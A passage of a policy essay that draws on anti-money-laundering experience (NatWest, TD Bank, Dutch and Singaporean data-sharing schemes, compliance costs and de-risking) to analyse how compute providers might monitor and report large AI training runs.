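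NatWest's monitoring software learned from past decisions, so closing an alert on Fowler Oldfield made a later alert on the company less likely.

All of these alerts would count as false in the banking industry's statistics. Staff warnings are supposed to be better than other alerts, since Redhead's interviewees thought that at least half of them led to a report, but none of the 11 staff warnings at NatWest led to a report on Fowler Oldfield.

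A shortage of money doesn't explain the failure either, because NatWest's parent group had authorized £700 million for its anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015. Cockerill accepted that the bank was trying to comply, but fined it £264.8 million, about 660 times the fees it had earned from Fowler Oldfield.

The case also suggests that defensive filing can have some value. In July 2014 the National Crime Agency asked NatWest about Fowler Oldfield because of the Scottish banknotes. If a nervous investigator at the bank had filed even a poor report, officials who already knew the company's name would probably have read it.

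#### Alerts that nobody combines

At a compute provider, the salesperson would have the role that the relationship manager has at a bank. The salesperson usually knows the most about why a customer's power use has changed, and a customer with 10,000 chips may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An engineer who receives an alert can't tell from the measurements whether a sudden change is due to a new product or a forbidden training run, so he will probably ask the salesperson.

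A provider could avoid some of NatWest's mistakes. It has far fewer large customers than a bank, so it could keep one file on each, with the contract, the declared use and every past alert, and give that file to whoever reviews the customer's next alert. NatWest now requires staff to escalate an account if they repeatedly decide not to report it. Computing providers would benefit from a similar rule that sends a customer's third unexplained alert to someone who didn't close the first two.

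The police call came two and a half years after Fowler Oldfield's first large cash deposits. In that time, a developer could finish several 100-day training runs.

### Customers who use several banks

Whether cash transactions count as structuring depends on their purpose. US regulations define structuring as making cash transactions in any amount, "at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", to evade the reporting requirements. The money itself can be legal. Even if Ruth Keller, the furniture seller, really earned her $28,000 from sofas, she committed a federal crime if she split it up to avoid a CTR, but not if she split it because she went to the bank after work each day.

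The definition covers transactions spread across several banks, but each bank mostly monitors only its own. Keller's bank noticed her three deposits because it received all of them. If she had used three banks, each would have seen one unremarkable deposit of under $10,000 from a shop. FinCEN wouldn't have known about the deposits, because the banks would have had nothing to report. US banks can exchange information voluntarily, but a bank that sees nothing odd has no reason to ask another about her.

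Professional launderers often work this way, with networks spread over several banks, as AML Intelligence (2023) explains.

#### The Dutch experiment

In July 2020, five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to screen their payments together. They hoped the combined data would reveal patterns that no bank could see in its own data. Together they handled about 10 billion transactions a year, according to NL Times' *Dutch banks want to team up to fight money laundering*.

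TMNL sent its alerts back to the banks concerned. Under the plan described in ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring*, each bank would investigate privately, decide alone whether to file a report, and not tell TMNL its decision, because of privacy law and the risk of tipping off the suspect. The banks would also keep their own monitoring systems, so the project added to their costs.

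This arrangement protected customers, but it made the results hard to measure. If TMNL flagged a chain of payments through three banks, it wouldn't learn that two of them had filed reports and the third had found an innocent explanation. It would have had even less information for improving its software than a single bank, which at least knows which of its own alerts led to reports.

The project's legal problems were worse. During a debate, a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament cited the data protection authority's warning of unprecedented mass surveillance. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had also recommended against joint monitoring. In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL didn't comply with the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Mondaq, *Joint Approach to Money Laundering by Dutch Banks Under Fire*). The banks began to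 wind TMNL down that July because they had reached the same conclusion, according to *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024).

The Dutch FIU called the decision "premature", O'Donoghue reported. The objection had some merit, since the new regulation doesn't apply until July 10, 2027, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. But the banks had little reason to keep paying for a system they expected to become illegal. TMNL's end is therefore little evidence of whether joint monitoring catches launderers. It does show that banks can build a joint system and run it for four years without a secure legal basis, and then lose it.

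#### Sharing after a suspicion

Singapore chose a narrower design. Its central bank opened a platform called COSMIC in April 2024, with six large banks as the first members. When a customer shows specified warning signs, a bank can use the platform to ask another bank about the customer, pass on information, or warn all the members. Sharing was voluntary in the first phase, and the platform concentrated on a few risks, such as the misuse of companies and trade finance.

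The European Union's regulation also allows banks to form information-sharing partnerships. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) presents these as an opening for cooperation after TMNL's failure. The partnerships mainly cover customers who pose, or might pose, a higher risk, so they resemble COSMIC more than TMNL.

Sharing of this kind is easier to defend because most customers' payment records stay with their own banks. It should help with a customer that somebody already suspects, like Fowler Oldfield. It also makes it harder for a launderer dropped by one bank to open an account at another. But it would not catch Keller's three deposits at three banks, because none of the banks would have a suspicion to share. To find her, the banks would have to combine data on customers who look innocent, which is what the Dutch privacy authorities objected to.

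### Companies whose owners nobody records

Combining data also requires knowing which customers are controlled by the same person. A launderer who controls three companies can look like three unrelated customers, even to a single bank.

In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies in the United States to report their real owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. According to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026), only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they don't have to name American owners. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans already filed.

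The rule depends on where a company was formed, so a foreigner who sets up a US company doesn't have to report owning it, but one who registers a foreign company in the US does. The Treasury acknowledged and accepted this gap, partly because banks still have to ask their corporate customers who owns them.

A bank's check on who owns a company is a weak safeguard, since the bank may usually take the customer's word. FinCEN presented its November 2026 proposal as a way to strengthen these checks, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence at Financial Institutions* (2026), but the proposal would also relax some of them. A bank that suspects a false answer will have no federal register of US companies to compare it with. Companies filled in the register themselves, so it wouldn't have proved who owned them, but investigators could have compared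 it with what the customer told the bank.

The 25 percent threshold leaves another gap. If five partners each own a fifth of a company, the bank has to identify only the person who controls it.

Better ownership records wouldn't have prevented every failure, though. One of the networks at TD Bank used at least five shell companies, which are companies with no real business. TD knew they were connected because the same people could sign for their accounts, but it filed no suspicious activity report on the network until law enforcement contacted it. By then, the first account had been open for 13 months and almost $120 million had moved through the network.

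### What pooling between compute providers would require

Any compute threshold gives customers a reason to divide their work so that each part falls below it. The November export rule counts linked data centers together, but apparently doesn't add up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. Seferis and Fist's screening procedure works across providers only if the providers share records.

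COSMIC's design wouldn't help much here, because each provider would see an ordinary customer and have nothing to share. Providers would have to do something closer to what the Dutch banks did, and report customers whom nobody suspects. But they could send much less information, because a joint monitor for banks needs the details of individual payments to find a pattern, while a pool that checks a compute threshold mainly needs each customer's total. If ten providers each sent one line a day on each of 200 large customers, the pool would receive 730,000 lines a year, compared with the Dutch banks' 10 billion transactions.

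#### The same customer and the same units

Each line would need a name that identifies the same customer at every provider. Minato Compute, a hypothetical operator near Osaka, rents chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. If another provider rents chips to a different subsidiary, the pool can add the two rentals together only if both providers record the parent company. The export rule already requires chip sellers to ask about parent companies. But when an operator in Ohio rents to a US company, it can't look up the customer's owner in a federal register.

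Providers would also have to measure computing in the same way. For capacity, they could use the export rule's measure, total processing performance. A limit on total operations would also require the hours of use and an agreed assumption about what share of their top speed the chips ran at. Without that agreement, a provider that assumes 30 percent and another that assumes 40 percent would report different totals for identical rentals.

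The reporting minimum would have to be well below the legal limit, as Seferis and Fist's screening limit is. A lower minimum reveals more, but it also brings universities and small start-ups into a database of companies that have done nothing suspicious.

#### Who holds the records

A list of who is renting how many chips would be commercially valuable because it could reveal that a company is about to train a new model. Several of the largest compute providers develop competing models or have invested in companies that do. Five banks could own TMNL together without much fear of exposing their commercial plans to each other, but an AI developer would reasonably object if its rivals ran the pool.

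A government agency would be better suited to adding up each customer's computing use across providers. Providers would report to the agency rather than to each other, and it could tell a provider only that a customer's total had passed the limit. Cryptographic methods could in principle calculate that total without revealing the separate amounts to anyone, but the agency would still have to trust the figures providers submitted.

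When the pool flags a customer, the provider or the agency that investigates should tell the pool's operator whether the total was real, a double count, or the combined usage of two companies with similar names. TMNL's design left out this feedback for privacy reasons, and a compute pool that copied that design would have no good way to correct its errors.

Governments would have to settle the legal questions before providers spend years building the system. Providers in Europe, for example, would need to know whether they may send records about a customer to an agency in the United States. A customer can also rent computing in several countries, so the governments of those countries would need an agreement to exchange totals. Financial intelligence units already answer each other's requests, but usually after someone has named a suspect. Pooling totals would require routine figures for every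 large customer. Some of those figures would have to come from countries that may prefer to attract data centers away from places that require reporting.

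## What monitoring costs and which customers lose service

US banks and credit unions probably spend several billion dollars a year on their anti-money-laundering duties. Most of this goes to checking customers and reviewing alerts, and very little to writing reports. Some customers also lose service, because banks tend to refuse customers who cost more to monitor than they bring in. Compute providers would have the same reason to refuse customers, although their largest customers are worth far more to them than a shop or a charity is to a bank.

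### How much banks spend

The most detailed figures are GAO's estimates of 2018 costs at 11 banks and credit unions. Direct costs (staff, software and outside contractors) ranged from about $14,000 at a very small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. These costs averaged about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and 0.6 percent at the three largest.

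GAO's sample of eleven banks can't represent the whole industry. GAO also left out fines and overheads such as office space. It chose banks that hadn't recently faced formal enforcement under these laws, so the sample excludes banks like TD, which spent too little for years and was then punished.

The largest banks spend much more than any in GAO's sample. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, 19 members reported spending a total of about $2.4 billion a year, an average of roughly $126 million each. These figures include checks against sanctions lists, and the institute was campaigning for lighter rules.

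For its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN used methods similar to those of GAO and a 2018 survey of community banks. It estimated that federally supervised banks and credit unions spend $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion a year in total, with a mean of about $598,700 per institution and a median of $414,300. The range appears to come from multiplying the median and the mean by roughly 9,000 institutions. A total is normally the mean times the number of institutions, so the upper end is probably the better estimate. FinCEN calls public data on these costs "scarce".

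Even the lower figure is about 19 times FinCEN's $190 million budget for fiscal year 2025. A government that creates a reporting duty pays only a small part of the cost.

Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025) cites a 2024 survey estimate of more than $60 billion a year in compliance costs, over ten times FinCEN's upper figure for banks. The estimate appears to include Canada and to come from a survey commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance data and software. Some of the gap is justified, because FinCEN's range leaves out casinos, brokers, insurers and other firms with similar duties.

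I still give the larger figure much less weight. Surveys like this typically ask managers about their budgets and scale the answers up to a whole industry, so a small error in the answers or the scaling can add billions. Managers may also count fraud prevention that a bank would pay for anyway. A company that sells ways to reduce compliance costs has a financial interest in making those costs look enormous. GAO estimated the cost of each task separately, which makes any mistakes easier to find.

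Trade associations also have an interest in reporting high costs. The American Fintech Council and another industry body surveyed their own members for a letter to FinCEN. Firms with high costs had the most reason to answer, and nearly 40 percent of respondents reported spending over $1 million a year on compliance staff.

FinCEN has tried to collect better data, though not from banks. In September 2025 it proposed a survey of compliance costs at nonbank firms such as casinos and money services businesses. According to American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*, FinCEN expected hundreds of thousands of firms to spend about eight hours each on their answers. Orrick (2026) reported that by May 2026 FinCEN had reduced the plan to a pilot survey that trade associations would distribute to money services businesses. The Treasury promised not to use the answers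 for supervision or enforcement, which should encourage honesty. But it also said that the answers might support deregulation, which gives firms a reason to submit high estimates.

### Costs that grow with customers and costs that don't

On average, 29 percent of direct costs at the banks in GAO's sample went to identifying and understanding customers, 25 percent to suspicious activity and 3 percent to currency transaction reports (CTRs). Another 18 percent went to written policies, staff training and independent testing, and 17 percent to software and consultants. Record keeping and searches for people under investigation made up most of the rest.

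| Task | Cost in GAO's sample | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a new customer | $5 to $44 per account | New customers, especially companies |
| Handling suspicious activity | $309 to $17,773 per SAR filed | Mostly the number of alerts |
| Filing a CTR | $3 to $12 per report | Large cash transactions |
| Independent testing | About $14,000 a year on average, outside the two largest banks | Almost fixed for a small bank |
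| Updating policies and risk assessments | About $1,800 a year on average at smaller banks | Almost fixed for a small bank |

The work of checking identities grows steadily with the number of new customers. Staff needed about half an hour to check a person and more than an hour to check a business, partly because they had to identify its owners. Checking Ruth Keller's furniture shop would have cost her bank about twice as much as checking Keller herself.

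Banks spend much more on handling alerts than on writing suspicious activity reports (SARs). Monitoring and investigation made up about 83 percent of the cost of SARs, and completing and filing them only about 7 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs. At $4,088 per SAR, it spent nearly $37,000, or about $5 per alert. Software that removed half the false alerts could therefore save much more than software that wrote the reports automatically. Filing also costs little once an investigator has done the work, which adds to the temptation to file defensively.

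The cost per SAR can mislead when a bank files very few. The $17,773 figure comes from a small bank that filed two, both about possible fraud against older customers, and worked roughly 80 hours on each. GAO's calculation also divides the cost of the bank's monitoring during the rest of the year between those two reports. The bank with the lowest cost, $309, mostly reported customers who split their cash deposits, and each case took less than two hours.

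#### Why small banks pay proportionally more

If a bank has fixed costs F, an additional cost v for each customer, and n customers, then

average cost per customer = F/n + v

Suppose the fixed cost F is $16,000, about what a smaller bank in the sample spent on independent testing and policies, and the cost per customer v is $10. A bank with 500 customers then pays $42 per customer, while a bank with 50,000 pays $10.32. The smaller bank has to recover the difference from its customers or accept a lower profit.

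Small banks also do some work by hand that large banks automate. In 2018 FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of people under investigation. One small credit union searched its records for each name separately. This took about eight hours per list and accounted for almost a third of its compliance costs. The other ten institutions used software and mostly needed an hour or less per list. Two community banks that checked 5,000 to 6,300 wire transfers by hand spent 13 to 16 percent of their compliance budgets on it, while the two largest banks each handled more than a million transfers with very little staff time.

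Larger banks don't save on every cost. When the duty to identify companies' owners took effect in 2018, a small credit union that opened one company account that year spent less than $100 preparing for it. The largest bank opened more than 36,000 such accounts and spent about $3.7 million, or roughly $100 per account. Large banks also offer more products and take riskier customers, so they need more elaborate controls. Independent testing alone cost the two largest banks about $400,000 and $600,000 a year.

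### Customers who cost more than they bring in

A bank that cares only about profit keeps a customer if

R > M + q × F

Here R is the profit from the customer before compliance costs, M is the cost of monitoring, F is now the fine for missing a crime, and q is the probability of having to pay it.

Suppose Keller's shop earns the bank $400 a year and costs $20 to monitor. A money-transfer firm that sends immigrants' wages home earns the bank $3,000, but the bank has to visit the firm, read its compliance manual and review dozens of alerts about its cash, which together cost $4,500. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 million fine adds an expected cost of $1,000, so the bank loses $2,500 a year on the account. It closes the account even though nobody at the bank suspects the firm of anything.

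Refusing or dropping whole groups of customers for this reason is called de-risking. At least six of GAO's 11 banks said they didn't offer accounts to money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms and check cashers. A representative of one bank said that, without higher fees, these accounts usually don't earn enough to cover the cost of monitoring them. In an earlier GAO survey, between 22 and 43 percent of banks had served money transmitters between 2014 and 2016. About a third of those banks had limited the number of these accounts because of their risk, most often citing rising compliance costs.

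A bank could charge these customers more, but only one of the 11 did. That one, a credit union with less than $200 million in assets, charged money services businesses a monthly fee to help pay for site visits and other monitoring. In 2018 it filed 17,691 CTRs, more than a quarter as many as the largest bank in the sample. Each cost about $3, the lowest cost among the 11. So a specialist may be able to monitor these businesses more cheaply when other banks refuse them. But if this credit union closed or stopped serving them, many would lose their accounts at the same time.

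The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023 also concluded that banks refused customers mainly because of profitability. It named smaller money services businesses, charities that work in dangerous places, and foreign banks that make few dollar payments as the customers most affected. A bank in a poor country needs an account at a larger bank to send or receive dollars. If it loses that account, its own customers may find it harder to pay for imports or receive money from relatives, even though no American bank assessed them.

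Some customers never appear in figures on closed accounts because the bank doesn't offer them a service. Five of the 11 banks GAO studied offered no online banking or didn't let people open accounts online, partly to avoid compliance costs. One small bank decided against opening a branch near a college campus because of the cost and risk of monitoring its many international students.

#### When a refusal is the right result

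The system is supposed to produce some refusals. A bank that decides it can't monitor a customer properly should probably turn that customer down. NatWest at first decided to turn down the gold dealer Fowler Oldfield, and if it had kept to that decision, it would never have handled the company's cash.

M measures how hard a customer is to check, but honest customers can be hard to check too. Suppose 1 in 100 money-transfer firms launders money. A bank that drops all 100 loses one launderer and 99 honest businesses. The launderer can look for a less careful bank, and some of the honest firms' customers may start sending cash with travellers, which no bank can see. A refusal based on evidence about one customer is much easier to defend than one based on the average cost of checking a group, but statistics on account closures rarely separate the two.

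US policy has mostly addressed motives other than cost. President Trump's executive order of August 2025 told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a supervisory concern, and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. A bank can still drop a money-transfer firm because it loses $2,500 a year on the account.

FinCEN acknowledges that overly broad de-risking can make payments expensive or impossible for the people affected, and it expects its April 2026 proposal to reduce the problem. I'm less sure it will. The proposal would make fines less likely, which lowers q. But FinCEN also tells banks in the proposal to direct more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers, which raises M for the customers that banks already find unprofitable. In the example, the bank would still lose $1,500 a year on the money-transfer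 firm even if it faced no risk of a fine.

### Which customers compute providers might refuse

Monitoring costs would rarely be a reason to refuse a large computing customer. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the limit in the November 2026 export rule, bring in about $13 million a year. Spending $50,000 to check such a customer would take less than 0.4 percent of that revenue.

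By contrast, a university group that wants 16 chips for a month would pay about $23,000, of which the provider might keep $5,000 as profit. If the group includes visiting researchers from several countries and its sponsor's ownership is unclear, a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost more than that profit. The provider would then do better to refuse the group, just as the small bank avoided the campus.

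Resellers, which rent chips in bulk and rent them out again to smaller customers, are the closest equivalent of money-transfer firms. A provider can see a reseller's total usage but not which customer accounts for each part, and the November rule can make the provider responsible for finding out. If a reseller has 400 small customers, the provider may find it cheaper to drop the reseller than to examine them all.

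Foreign customers are harder to check than domestic ones if their owners appear only in a foreign register, or in none. A lawful Singapore start-up financed through three offshore funds may take weeks to investigate. The November rule's treatment of red flags makes such uncertainty about ownership expensive.

#### Smaller providers

Fixed compliance costs would burden small cloud companies more than large ones, much as they do with banks. Suppose a provider spends $500,000 a year to measure customers' use, keep ownership records and get legal advice. A company that rents out 2,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour earns about $35 million, so compliance takes 1.4 percent of its revenue. For a company renting out 200,000 at the same price, $500,000 would be 0.014 percent of revenue. The larger company would spend more than that on compliance, but probably not 100 times as much.

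A capacity limit protects the smallest providers. A company with only 500 H100s can't exceed 12 million TPP even if restricted companies rent all of them, unless its site is linked to others. It can prove this with just an inventory. The heaviest burden relative to revenue therefore falls on companies somewhat above the limit, which must examine their customers but can't yet spread the cost over many chips.

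Larger operators could save some work in the same way. One with 4,000 H100s could check the customers who rent 3,400 of them and, if none is restricted, skip checking those who rent the other 600. Even if restricted companies rented all 600, their combined total would stay under the limit. BIS or a chip seller might not accept this argument, because BIS expects sellers to keep records of a data center's customer checks, as National Law Review noted.

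### Whether lawful customers would leave US providers

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that often opposes new technology regulation, has argued that customer checks would drive lawful foreign customers to non-US cloud companies. A law-abiding German engineering firm, for example, may prefer a provider that doesn't ask who owns the firm or report its computing use to the US government. If enough such customers left, US companies would lose revenue and the US government could no longer monitor those customers' computing.

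Egan and Heim answer that a high threshold confines the burden to very few customers. This works well for their own scheme, because the engineering firm would never reach the threshold and the provider wouldn't ask it anything new. It works less well for the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which would have required US providers to identify all their foreign customers, however little computing they used.

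The November rule also has a threshold, but it may exempt fewer customers than the one Egan and Heim propose. They would apply the limit to each customer separately, so a provider could ignore small customers. The November limit may apply to all of a data center's restricted customers combined, in which case a hundred small ones could exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concluded that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base.

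A small number of customers can account for a lot of money. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These figures come from Patel's own research and are not audited, but if they are even roughly right, a rule that affects a handful of customers could cost some data centers most of their business.

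Much of that loss would be intentional, since the rule targets restricted companies. It is a cost to the data centers, but it isn't evidence that the rule drives away the wrong people. The think tank's argument concerns customers like the German firm, and the November rule is less likely to have the predicted effect on them. The rule applies to data centers abroad no matter who owns them, so a customer can't avoid it by leaving a US company for a Malaysian or French one that uses the same chips. It also covers foreign equipment that contains Nvidia chips, because it removes the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US parts.

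A customer can also avoid the rule by renting chips that US export law doesn't cover, such as Chinese ones, if they are good enough for its work, or by renting in the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. US data centers might therefore gain customers, although they were expected to lose some because of the rule. US companies also get an advantage in Malaysia and the four other countries where all advanced chips now need a license, because they can send monthly reports instead.

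It is too early to measure how many customers companies have lost because of the rule, since the licensing deadline for existing arrangements isn't until February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised companies to assess possible service interruptions and lost revenue before then. BIS will consider license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so some restricted customers may be able to keep their service.

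Even after February, a fall in foreign rentals alone won't show how many lawful customers lost service. Minato Compute, the hypothetical operator near Osaka, might drop the Shenzhen company's subsidiary because it couldn't get a license, and a Singapore reseller because checking its clients was too expensive. To tell these cases apart, BIS would have to ask operators to record whom they refused and why. Banks have refused customers for decades without leaving a usable record of this kind, which is one reason there is still so little evidence on de-risking.

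## Which differences between money and computing change the prediction

Most of the differences between money and computing make it easier to require a report on every very large training run, and harder to search all AI workloads for suspicious ones. The reports would resemble currency transaction reports (CTRs), and the search would resemble the monitoring that leads to suspicious activity reports (SARs). With the illustrative inputs used below, the reporting rule produces a few hundred reports a year, and the search produces about 60,000 alerts. The search could still be worth its cost if it stopped a disaster, but staff would have to recognize the relevant alert among all the others.

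### Few providers and countable chips

The United States has about 9,000 federally supervised banks and credit unions, while Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs. Having so few companies to monitor helps most with enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the cash reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and banks mostly didn't comply. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Regulators can easily overlook one bank among thousands that files no reports, but an official could compare ten providers' reports with their chip purchases by hand.

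A gap in monitoring also matters more at a computing provider than at a bank, because there are fewer providers. TD Bank's software failed to screen 74 percent of its payments by value, but TD was one of thousands of banks. If one of ten equally large providers had the same gap, more than 7 percent of computing capacity would go unmonitored, and a developer who wanted to avoid monitoring would need only that one provider.

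This advantage disappears if the government sets a low limit. Far more than ten companies own the 758 H100 chips needed to exceed the limit in the November 2026 export rule, so supervising them would be more like supervising banks.

Chips are also easier to track than money. Ansari lists three properties that make computing easier to govern than data or algorithms: large training runs need a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations is measurable. Ruth Keller's bank can't tell how much cash she keeps in her furniture shop, but an inspector can count the chips at Minato Compute, the hypothetical operator near Osaka, and compare the count with its electricity bill.

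Electricity use alone is a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million, so the power used per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. An inspector who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 chips would estimate about 1 million H100-equivalents, about 700,000 too few.

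So the inspector also needs an inventory, which soon goes out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales had always grown at that rate, a year-old inventory would miss 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold.

Chips can also go missing after they are sold and before they are registered. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. Working together at the speed assumed in earlier examples, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A count of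 the chips in registered data centers wouldn't include smuggled chips.

Better meters could eventually help. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to cheat because they were built for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, regulators depend on providers' records and occasional inspections.

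### A report on every large training run

Very few customers can pay for the largest training runs, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, made by about a dozen developers, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Another 22 models might exceed that figure. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

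This is the latest public count of its kind, but its newest models date from the first half of 2025, so the true number must now be higher. Many of the estimates are also guesses based on test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A reporting duty would replace these guesses with the provider's own records.

Forecasts are the best substitute for a current count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. The two forecasts are roughly compatible.

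In Epoch's middle scenario, the number of models above 10^26 grows by 205 in three years, or about 68 a year. Developers also run training jobs that never lead to a public model, because the run fails or the company keeps the result private. Nobody outside the companies knows how many. If we assume, for illustration, five reportable runs for every published model, the agency would receive about 340 reports a year. Eight engineers could handle them if each report took one engineer a week, as in the earlier example. If there were ten times as many reports, the agency would need about 76 engineers, still far fewer people than FinCEN employs.

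A lower threshold could add a lot of work. A million H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year at the assumed speed. A developer that used a tenth of that capacity for runs just above 10^26 operations would complete about 12 a year, compared with about 125 if the runs were just above 10^25. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

#### Keeping the threshold useful

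The European Union's AI Act uses the lower figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

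A government could instead tie the threshold to the largest current model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at a tenth of that model's training compute would cover about 15 new models a year and that this number would stay roughly stable, though the uncertainty is wide. The agency could plan its staffing around that number.

But a moving threshold soon stops covering models that were once worrying. In Epoch's middle scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. If developers also need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability, a model that just reaches the threshold this year could be matched next year with a fourteenth of the operations that would then trigger a report. A government that uses a moving threshold has to believe that last year's dangerous capabilities are no longer dangerous, perhaps because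 defenses have improved.

The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers also use a lot of computing for experiments to find better training methods, and many of those experiments are probably too small to report.

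A criminal who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, doesn't need a large training run. Seferis and Fist cite research showing that users can cheaply remove such a model's safety training. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Seferis and Fist also identify one way to split a large training run that would defeat their screening procedure. If separate data centers could train parts of a model while exchanging almost no data, the provider would see nothing to connect the data centers. Researchers have cut the necessary communication by a factor of about 500, but only with small models and four servers of eight chips each. Whether the method works for frontier models is unknown.

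### A search with no settled offense

Courts have decided many cases about what counts as money laundering, but no comparable law defines a suspicious AI workload. A restricted company that uses too many chips may break the export rule, but that offense depends on who the customer is and how much it uses.

The 2024 Commerce Department proposal tried to describe the dangerous cases, which it defined as large models that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". Its examples of such activity included social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and generating misinformation. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, Lu (2025) objects that the proposal didn't explain how anyone would determine whether a model had these capabilities. Almost any good chatbot can write a misleading email, so a provider that read the definition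 literally would report nearly every large model, while one that read it narrowly would have to guess which models the government cared about.

A search for suspicious workloads would probably do worse than bank monitoring, because there are few or no confirmed cases to learn from.

It would also cover far more workloads than a duty limited to large training runs. Suppose providers run 1 million AI workloads a month and their software flags 0.5 percent of them. That gives 5,000 alerts a month, or 60,000 a year. If there is one real case a year and the software catches it, one alert in 60,000 is true.

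| | Report on every large run | Search for suspicious workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered per year | 340 training runs above 10^26 operations | 12 million AI workloads |
| Share flagged | All | 0.5% |
| Reports or alerts per year | 340 | 60,000 |
| Staff at one hour per case | Less than 1 | About 33 |
| Staff at one week per case | About 8 | About 1,330 |

The first column uses Epoch's forecast of 68 published models a year, and all the other inputs in the table are illustrative. The two columns also measure different things. A report on a large run is correct if the run exceeded the threshold, whether or not anyone meant harm, so "false alerts" are rare. The officials who receive the report still have to decide whether the run matters.

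The formula for true alerts shows that the second column would be hard to improve. For one alert in ten to be true, the software could flag only nine innocent workloads a year out of 12 million, a false-positive rate below one in a million. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a simulated power meter with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, which would produce 12,000 false alerts a year.

Providers could narrow the search to customers with more than, say, 1,000 chips. This would exclude most workloads and probably most false alerts. But the narrower the search, the more it resembles the report on large runs, and it would miss the small workloads that were the main reason to search broadly.

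### What one catch has to be worth

One true alert in 60,000 sounds hopeless, and for ordinary crime it would be. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the catch prevents. Monitoring pays for itself if

chance of a catch × harm avoided > cost

"Chance" here means the probability that monitoring stops a harmful event in a given year, and "cost" includes the burden on innocent customers. If monitoring can stop several events a year, the expected number stopped replaces the chance.

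Suppose reviewing an alert costs $2,000 on average, including the disruption to the customer. The 60,000 alerts then cost $120 million a year. If each catch prevented a $1 million theft, the system would need 120 catches a year to break even. If each catch prevented a $100 billion disaster, the system would need only a 0.12 percent chance of a catch each year, or about one catch and 50 million false alerts every 830 years.

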